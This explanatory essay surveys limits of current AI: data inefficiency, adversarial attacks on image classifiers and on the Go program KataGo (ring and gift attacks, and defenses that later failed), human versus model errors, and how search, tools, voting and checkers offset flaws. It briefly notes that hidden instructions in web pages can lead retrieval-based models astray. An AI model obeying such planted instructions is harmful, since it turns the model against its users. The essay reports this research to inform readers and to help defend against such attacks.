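With the study's estimates of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more.

Commenters on Patel's essay objected that text prediction is the wrong measure, because people are worse at it than language models and a small drop in prediction error might greatly improve the ability to learn new tasks. Both points are reasonable, and the formula may not hold for networks far larger than those used to fit it. But anyone who explains the data gap by network size alone now needs evidence that the formula misses a large effect.

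People can also go over their experiences again in memory, so perhaps models should be allowed several passes over their data. For up to four passes, training on the same text again helps a model almost as much as training on new text. EfficientZero V2, a program that plays video games, goes further by also training in a simulation of the game that it has learned. After two hours of real play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It still scored below the human on Frostbite, the game that Lake and colleagues used in 2016 to illustrate how much data models need.

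Byrnes doubts that people gain much from replaying memories, because replay mostly takes the place of paying attention to something new. Even if people gain as much from replay as models do, the effect is modest. If size accounts for a factor of ten and repetition for a factor of four, together they would reduce a ratio of 200,000 to 5,000.

The objections show that the headline ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, perhaps greatly. They do less to explain why a trained model should need so many examples to learn one more skill, since it has already learned from a large amount of data. Size could still be part of the reason, as could the kinds of experience that text leaves out.

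### Does the gap matter if developers can buy data?

Patel thinks models can be very valuable even if they learn less efficiently than people. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would reach retirement age before finishing, but a developer can train a model on that code in months and spread the cost over billions of uses.

The number of users therefore matters a great deal. If expert examples of a skill cost $10 million, the data costs $10 per user when a million people use the result, but $500,000 per user when only 20 people in one company do that kind of work. Patel expects data inefficiency to matter most in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

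Developers can also generate data, and Chollet thinks they did this for ARC's second version by inventing puzzles. The LessWrong post describes an experiment with ordinary text in which researchers trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. Adding these documents to the training data produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. But generating data takes computing power, and it is hardest where no program can check the quality of the work.

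A reader named Nathan replied to Patel that researchers should build on what AI does well instead of trying to copy human learning. Patel agreed that developers have good reason to keep scaling what works. But he thought models that are already so useful would become "far scarier and wilder" if they could also learn as efficiently as people.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. An inefficient learner might still discover a better learning method, just as human engineers who calculate slowly built fast computers, so the plan isn't strictly circular, though another reader called it that. It is harder to say whether models can do such research without many examples to learn from.

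Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects models' need for so much data to slow progress but not stop it. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most of them, partly from the millions of posts and programs people have written about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and that AI's successors will have to learn from whatever examples it can generate.

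Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. That would be plenty for common occupations if employers agreed to share the data, but many now refuse because it helps set them apart from competitors. For a role that only one person fills, a model would have to learn by following that person, as an apprentice does, so buying more data could not make up for learning slowly.

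## Does losing to simple attacks put a ceiling on a superhuman system?

Whether losing to simple attacks puts a ceiling on a Go program depends on whom it plays. These losses have not stopped Go programs from getting stronger against ordinary opponents. But a program that outplays every professional can still lose to a strong amateur who knows its weakness, and three defenses that researchers tested in 2024 all failed against newly trained attackers.

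### Small changes to pictures

To make an adversarial picture, such as the panda that a network labels a gibbon, the attacker may change each of the picture's numbers by at most a small amount ε, and looks for the permitted change that raises the network's error most:

worst-case error = max L(x + δ), where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, δ is the change and L is the error. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, researchers often set ε at 8, a change people barely notice.

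Such small changes can do so much damage because there are so many of them. A simple classifier might multiply each number in the picture by a weight and add up the results. If there are n numbers and every weight has size w, moving each number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by n × w × ε. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by only √n × w × ε, because the changes mostly cancel out. A color photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, so the attacker's change has almost 400 times the effect of noise. Deep networks are more complicated, but many respond similarly to small changes.

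High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't protect a classifier from attack, because a test made of such photographs almost never includes a pattern tuned to fool that particular network. A classifier could get 99% of the test right even if an attacker could alter nearly every picture in it to cause a mistake.

The main defense is adversarial training. At each step of training, the computer searches for a damaging change to the example, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer anyway. If the search takes ten passes through the network, training takes about eleven times as much computation. The network often loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures too, because it has to stop using clues that are usually reliable but easy to tamper with. It is also much less protected against kinds of change that it did not train on. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial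 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call the method "somewhat effective if computationally expensive".

Wang and colleagues chose Go to test whether a more capable system can still be fooled, because the best Go programs already play far better than any person. Image classifiers might be fooled only because they don't see well enough.

### How KataGo loses

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A connected group of stones stays on the board while it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

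DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, is stronger. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, which guides the program's search through possible continuations. Its number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move, and more visits make it stronger. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

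Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, moving from early versions to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could not read the network's weights, and it could win only by making legal moves.

An adversary trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favored the adversary. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

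They trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a much deeper weakness. This adversary makes a small, safe group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but plays elsewhere, typically estimating its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the stones. The attack also works without the patch:

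| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and it still lost most games to an adversary that used 600 visits. This roughly 2,400-fold increase in search prevented only a quarter of its losses.

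People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine is a strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess, so the attack still takes skill.

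### Why a weak player can beat a strong one

The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This is called non-transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors has it too.

Non-transitivity makes ordinary ratings misleading. Under the Elo system, which chess and Go players use, a player rated d points above an opponent should score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

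A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. Based only on its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated by far the strongest player in the world, but its games against amateurs would put it near the bottom, so no single rating can predict both results.

Self-play can correct a weakness only if the program reaches the positions that expose it. Theory and earlier research had still given reasons to expect self-play to prevent losses to simple attacks. In theory, certain idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, since the other side can attack each weakness. Earlier research had also suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

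Wu gave a plausible explanation for the failure in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly exchanged information with its immediate neighbors. The network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones, but in a ring a total can come back to where it started and be counted again, so a ring with four liberties might look as if it had eight or twelve.

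Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a faulty method of counting would do KataGo almost no harm in training. He also found that the misjudgment consistently disappeared when he edited the position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgment, though Wu was only about 70% confident in his wider explanation.

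KataGo's failure resembles that of Marcus's old network, which copied even numbers correctly and got odd ones wrong. Both systems learned a rule that matched the real one on nearly all their training examples but differed from it elsewhere. KataGo could still become superhuman, though, because almost nobody played the positions where its rule was wrong.

Other programs share the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to human amateurs and should win almost no games against these programs. People have since used ring attacks to beat both programs and Tencent's FineArt.

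### Three defenses that failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits had won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with about half as much computing power as before. It won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring attack.

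In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly:

- Positional training continues the developers' approach. By late 2023, the network had trained on more than twice as many of these positions as the version from May.
- Iterated training alternates attack and defense. An adversary learns to beat KataGo, KataGo trains against it, and the process repeats for nine rounds.
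- A vision transformer replaces the convolutional network. It lets every point on the board exchange information directly with every other point, so a ring should be easier to recognize.

Each defense worked well or fairly well against the original adversary, and each lost to new ones:

| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
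| Positional training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Iterated training | Ring built from loosely connected stones | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return immediately. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that KataGo had treated as dead then survives. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, but evidently fails to use it here.

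The defenses made some attacks harder. The adversary with loosely connected stones won only 4% of its games when the defender's visits rose from 512 to 4,096. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes another ring attack, on the December 2023 network, whose win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Still, losing 27% of games is a terrible result for a program that should always beat an opponent this weak.

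The transformer's defeat is also evidence against part of Wu's explanation. If the weakness came only from passing totals between neighboring points, a network without that restriction should have avoided it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that always plays an opponent like itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. This fits well with Wu's point that rings are rare. But the transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better.

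Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on what you measure. In the iterated training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which seems to favor defenders. But each defense covered little beyond the attacks it was trained on, and defenders can't tell how many weaknesses are left when an attacker needs only one. The final attacker also used only about a quarter as much computing power as KataGo's whole training.

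### Has anyone fixed it since?

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. This is encouraging, but the attacks were old ones designed to beat KataGo. Positional training had also stopped the original adversary, but it failed once an attacker could adapt.

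KataGo now has its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new version is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it does not mention ring attacks. Training a new adversary against these networks, as Tseng and colleagues did with theirs, would test whether they are vulnerable to such attacks.

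Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, believes the weakness remains. In an August 2026 livestream, he said that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng. He credited research that set very weak programs against strong ones, which sounds like the work of Wang and colleagues. The article gives no game records or program versions, so his remarks are weak evidence about the newest networks.

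### Average and worst-case performance

An attack that wins nearly every time may hardly change a program's average results. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against people who use the attack. If a share a of its opponents use it, then:

average win rate = 99% − 96% × a

If one opponent in 1,000 uses the attack, the program wins 98.9% of its games. If half of them do, it wins 51%, and if all of them do, it wins 3%. Only the opponents differ between these cases, so the program's worst-case performance, meaning its win rate against the opponent best able to exploit it, is at most 3% in all of them.

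A match in July 2026 shows how much the two measures can differ. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to Ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds for each move in the deciding game, while Shin had five hours in total. Shin planned to avoid fights and secure territory, which is ordinary good play, not a trick. Most people in the Go world had expected him to lose, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap.

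In ordinary play, the best human in the world received a two-stone handicap and narrowly won the series. An amateur using the ring attack gave KataGo nine stones and won. The eleven-stone difference is only a rough illustration, because the games involved different versions and time limits.

### Is this a ceiling?

If a ceiling means that the flaw stops a system from improving, the evidence from Go suggests there isn't one. Before 2022, KataGo had become the strongest freely available program without anyone exploiting the flaw. It kept getting stronger in ordinary play after the attack became public, although its developers had not removed the weakness. A prediction in 2016 that programs with such blind spots could never surpass the best professionals would have been wrong.

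The flaw also doesn't set a limit in principle. Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so perfect play exists, and no opponent could exploit a program that achieved it. Nobody can compute perfect play for a full-sized board, so every real program has some weaknesses, but they need not be so easy to find and exploit. Wang and colleagues think that far more adversarial training might make attacks impractical to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wide variety of opponents instead of copies of the same program.

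The argument for a ceiling is much stronger where opponents can choose how to play. An attacker can look for a single weakness, so good average performance does not help much. Wang and colleagues give automated financial trading as an example of a system that others would have good reason to exploit. Language models also face people who want to exploit them, and some hostile inputs still succeed. Better average performance may increase the danger if it persuades people to rely on these systems for more important work.

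Two features of the Go experiments make the problem look somewhat worse than it would be in practice. The adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit, which is possible with a free program but harder with one a company keeps private. KataGo's weights also stayed fixed during the attack, whereas a person who lost a large ring of stones would watch for the trick in the next game, and a developer who saw the losses could update the program. However, the attack also worked on programs the adversary had never trained against, so keeping a network private offers only partial protection.

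### Does KataGo deserve to be called superhuman?

The forum post argued that it does not, since strong human players can beat KataGo. One commenter objected that the credit belonged to the computer that found the attack, using a substantial fraction of KataGo's training compute. The poster compared this to a chess player who studies an opponent's games with a computer before a match. If the computer finds a winning line and the player remembers it, the player still wins the game.

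Another reply was that the comparison doesn't hold if the player can practice millions of times against a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated chess player. Nobody can prepare for a human opponent like this, so we don't know what such practice would reveal. The author expected it to reveal flaws, but only ones that another top player could exploit. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. It also identifies what is odd about KataGo, since strong players' weaknesses don't usually let them lose to an opponent whom beginners can beat.

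Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. None of the versions they tested met this standard, because people can learn to defend against a ring attack from a short explanation. KataGo has been superhuman for years by the usual standard of results in ordinary games.

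## Do people fail in the same ways?

People share several flaws that critics find in AI models. They misquote sources, remember things that never happened, and accept bad arguments when the conclusion sounds plausible. Even pictures altered to fool a network can sway people a little. But people and models often get different questions wrong, and which of them scores higher can depend on how researchers test the people.

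Critics often argue that a model doesn't understand what it is doing because it made a certain mistake. This argument works only if nothing with understanding would make that mistake, so it fails if competent people make it too. A shared mistake doesn't show that the model does understand, because people and models can make it for different reasons. The error rate also matters, since someone who gets one sum in a hundred wrong probably knows how to add, while someone who gets half of them wrong may not.

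### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" probably knows the past tense and made a slip, while one who can't follow Mandarin doesn't know the language.

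Psychologists who study babies and animals have ways to tell whether a subject lacks an ability or has it but can't show it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, so they probably do know something about it and are just clumsy with their hands. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to find out whether only his vocal tract kept him from speaking. He learned some words but no grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

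To compare machines with people, Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each. For example, some networks label a certain noise pattern as a crossword puzzle, which seems absurd, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels and couldn't say that the pattern was meaningless. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

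Some gaps can't be explained this way. In one experiment, researchers trained nine image networks to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network still performed at chance after a million. Firestone took this as a real difference, since nothing about the test obviously favored people. But the difference may not hold for all networks of that type. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later argued that networks might not need the feedback connections that others had thought necessary for visual reasoning.

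The distinction can also become an excuse, since a defender could blame any failure on the conditions of the test. It helps only if changing the conditions makes the failure go away. That happened when Koplow and colleagues let models run code on puzzles they couldn't solve without it, so those failures were mostly failures of performance. Such failures still matter to people who rely on the answers.

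### Idealised people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that popular criticisms of deep learning compare machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Researchers once made a similar mistake when they compared children who sat on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced a stranger through Plexiglas.

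Buckner thinks critics undercount the data people learn from. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and its brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner would count tens of thousands of examples where critics might count one. Counting this way narrows the gap between how much data people and models learn from, but more for pictures than for language, because seeing a sentence from another angle doesn't add a new example.

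He also answers the complaint that nobody can read a network's reasons from its weights. People's explanations of their own behavior can be made up. Some patients have had the connection between the two halves of their brain cut to treat seizures. If researchers show an instruction to walk only to the right half, the patient gets up. Asked why, the patient may say they wanted a Coke, because the left half, which controls most speech, never received the instruction. Healthy people do something similar in "choice blindness" experiments. After they choose an item, the researcher secretly swaps it for another, and most of them readily explain why they chose the replacement.

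These explanations closely resemble hallucinations, since they sound plausible but have no basis in what happened. But Buckner deliberately left out language, cause and effect, and transfer to very different tasks, which he considered open questions, so his rebuttals don't address some of Marcus's main complaints.

### How often do people make comparable errors?

Scientists often misreport their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that a medical text attributes to a source. They estimate that 16.9% are wrong and 8.0% are seriously wrong, which usually means the source doesn't support the claim at all. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes cases where a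 text cites a review instead of the original study, which is poor practice but doesn't necessarily make the claim false.

Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the rate at 25.4%. Much of the difference comes from how they counted. Articles cite each source about 1.56 times on average, so 100 sources produce about 156 quotations. If 25 of those are wrong, the error rate is 25% per source but 16% per quotation. When they recalculated the rate per quotation for the 28 older studies, estimating the number of quotations where necessary, it was 17.0%.

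Neither figure is directly comparable with the 56.7% rate of invented citations that Naboulsi found in small models. The medical writers misdescribed real sources that they could have reread, while the models invented theirs.

False memories are closer to the mistakes of a model that answers without looking anything up. In 1995 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott gave people lists of words related to a missing one, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake" for "sleep". When people recalled the lists, they included the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. The lists were meant to provoke this mistake, so the figures don't show how often everyday memories are false.

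People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, even when its logic stays the same. Consider two arguments:

- All cats are animals, and some animals are black, so some cats are black.
- All cats are animals, and some animals are dogs, so some cats are dogs.

Both arguments are invalid, because the black animals and the dogs need not be cats. But people are more likely to accept the first, since its conclusion is true. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

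Lampinen and colleagues tested 985 people and five language models, including GPT-3.5, on three kinds of logic problem. When judging arguments, the people and all five models did better if the believable answer was also the logical one. The hardest problem was a card puzzle. In its classic version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but many people choose D and 3.

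Overall, people did no better on such puzzles than they would have by picking two cards at random, which gives the right answer one time in six. The models generally did better than people. Both tended to do better when the rule was realistic, such as having to show a passport to travel abroad. The models all date from 2023 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning, so today's reasoning models may be less swayed by belief.

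### Pictures that fool people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures so that ten image networks would misclassify them, such as by labeling a cat as a dog. They showed 38 people the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. They changed brightness values by up to 32 out of 255, four times the limit researchers often use, so people could notice the changes but would still see a cat if they had time. To check that the changes didn't just make the pictures harder to see, they also tested pictures with the same pattern of changes added upside down.

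| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the pattern upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the alteration favored more often than expected by chance. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and found a similar bias even when the alterations changed pixel values by no more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

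People respond to some of the same subtle patterns as networks, but much less strongly. Elsayed and colleagues' image alterations fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, even though neither network was used to design them. The alterations generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

Researchers can get very different human baselines from the same test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 models the same 960 two-choice questions about pictures. They varied how long people could look at each picture and whether people knew the question before seeing it.

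| Time to look | Question shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | Only after the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

A model that scored 75% would beat people who only glimpsed the pictures but lose to people who knew the question and took their time. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first group, but only six beat the second.

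Even the second group scored lower than people can. It scored 60.6% on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, while the test's creators had reported a human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants couldn't zoom in, which may explain much of the gap.

Effort and expertise matter too. On the card puzzle, the slowest 15% of people in Lampinen and colleagues' study did better than chance with realistic rules, though a £0.50 bonus for the right answer made no clear difference. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving ARC puzzles, warns that its averages might have differed with other pay, time pressure or participants.

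A weak baseline can make a model look impressive. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study that compared ChatGPT with physicians answering questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. A doctor's quick reply to a stranger online is poor evidence of how well the same doctor advises patients in a clinic.

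Sometimes a test's answer key is at fault. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a comment was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that test would often disagree with people about what counts as supportive.

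The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital that might replace its radiologists with a model should compare it with those radiologists, working with their usual equipment and at their usual pace. But a mistake doesn't rule out understanding if some competent people also make it under fair conditions.

Readers can judge a human baseline only if researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired and can't set aside what they already know.

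Few reports give this much detail. Kang and colleagues found that, of 101 reports that introduced visual question answering tests, 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that the reports included many of the details inconsistently.

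### Do people and models miss the same questions?

Two students who each get 80% in a test may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. Researchers often measure how far two sets of answers exceed this kind of chance agreement with a statistic called kappa:

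κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In Kang and colleagues' study, the closest matches between a model and a group of people had a kappa of about 0.4. When people knew the question and took their time, the average kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63. So the models' difficulties partly overlapped with people's, but less than people's difficulties overlapped with each other's.

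Most of the stronger models made mistakes that overlapped best with those of people who had unlimited time. But the questions that only the models got right came mainly from tests like V*, which involve small details in large pictures. People may have missed these because the details were hard to see on the screen, not because they understood less.

Lampinen and colleagues also found both similarities and differences between models and people. Models tended to get the same arguments wrong as people, and they were less confident on problems that took people longer. On the card puzzle, though, models made the typical human mistake less often, and more often chose a card like F, which is irrelevant to the rule. Some of these differences depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

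Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" AI, which scores as well as people, from "human-like" AI, which resembles people in its errors and uncertainty. A model can be one without the other. For mathematics or medicine, most users would want human-level accuracy without human errors.

### Are human errors easier to live with?

Skeptics can accept that people make similar mistakes and still object that human mistakes are easier to manage, partly because people's abilities are easier to predict. *Performance and Competence*, a post on an academic blog, reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that a person who does one intellectually demanding task well can probably do many others, but that this doesn't hold for machines. The uneven abilities of current models support his argument, since these models have solved famous open problems but designed no useful tests for METR.

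People often know when they are unsure, as skeptics can point out, but not always. People in choice-blindness experiments explain choices they never made without noticing anything wrong, and Roediger and McDermott's participants were often confident that they had heard a word that was not on the list. Some models also rarely guess, as Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows. People and models therefore differ in degree in this respect, and how much they differ depends on the model.

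A further objection is that institutions catch human errors, through peer review in science and editors at newspapers. The misquotation figures show how much these checks can miss, since most of the errors were in published journal articles. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s, though journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite them, tended to have slightly fewer errors. Nobody counted the mistakes that reviewers and editors caught before publication, so the figures don't show that checking is useless.

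Such checks work best when the checkers make different mistakes. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, but different models may do so less often. In Kang and colleagues' study, only two of 518 picture questions that people answered correctly were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models.

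## How far do search, tools and checkers make up for the flaws?

Search, tools and checkers prevent much of the harm from some of these flaws, although the flaws remain in the model. They help most where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because a system can then be almost always right even if its model is usually wrong. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and several independent programs checked the proof, but most kinds of work have no checker nearly as good.

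### Looking things up

A model that answers from its weights alone will probably get a birthday wrong if its training text mentioned it only once. Retrieval lets the model read the answer instead of remembering it. A typical system works in three steps:

1. Software cuts a collection of documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
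2. It turns the user's question into a list of the same kind and finds the passages with the closest lists.
3. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them, often citing a passage for each claim.

Search mainly addresses hallucination. It also reduces the need for training data, since one document in the prompt can replace many training examples.

A model with a search engine still needs to abstain when the search fails. The search can miss the right passage, and the model can misread a passage it finds. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model reads it correctly 98% of the time. The system then answers about 93% of questions correctly. If the model guesses wrongly whenever the search fails, it gives false answers to the other 7%. If it instead replies that it found nothing, it gives false answers to only about 2%.

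Early commercial tools fell well short of this. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools that retrieved documents before answering. They found that the tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support their answers, on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates. But some causes of error don't depend on the model's strength, such as a search that returns a decision a higher court has since overturned.

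Retrieval can also make simple attacks easier. Anyone who can edit a web page can hide instructions in it, and a model that reads the page may follow them. Some models followed conflicting instructions that Golsefid added to arithmetic problems.

### Running code and taking votes

To multiply 4,817 by 9,263 without tools, a model must write out the digits as text, and a single error makes the answer wrong. With a code interpreter, the model writes a one-line program, and the computer runs it and adds the exact result to the prompt. Code interpreters address the errors that build up over long calculations, and models used them to solve the longer hidden-rule puzzles that Koplow and colleagues devised.

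A code interpreter doesn't check whether a model has chosen the right calculation. The model that subtracted five kiwis from the total because they were small had misread the question, so it would still have answered 185 instead of 190 if it had used a program to do the arithmetic.

Voting needs no tool. The software runs the same question many times, with random variation in the reasoning, and keeps the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and each run is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 runs is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 runs is right 98% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%, so voting makes the result worse.

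When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can pick the right one even if most runs are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters its errors over dozens of others, the right answer will usually win. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Voting therefore corrects random errors but does little about a misunderstanding that the runs share. It also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or single moves in a puzzle, so it is much harder to use for something like a business plan.

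### The arithmetic of checking

A checker can pick out a right answer even if it appears only once. If each try is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model is right 5% of the time and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 90 tries is right is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%. A perfect checker rejects every wrong answer and passes the right one, so the model and checker together fail about once in 100 problems. When they fail, they return no answer instead of a false one.

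Now suppose the checker passes 1% of wrong answers and still passes every right one. Each try then has a 5% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 0.95% chance (1% of 95%) of producing a wrong one that passes. If the system stops at the first answer that passes, then after up to 90 tries it returns the right answer 84% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time, compared with no wrong answers when the checker rejects them all.

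More tries don't help, because nearly every run has already stopped. What matters is how the right answers compare in number with the wrong ones that get through. If f is the checker's false-accept rate, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

| Model right per try | Wrong answers the checker passes | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 100% |
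| 5% | 1 in 100 | 84% |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

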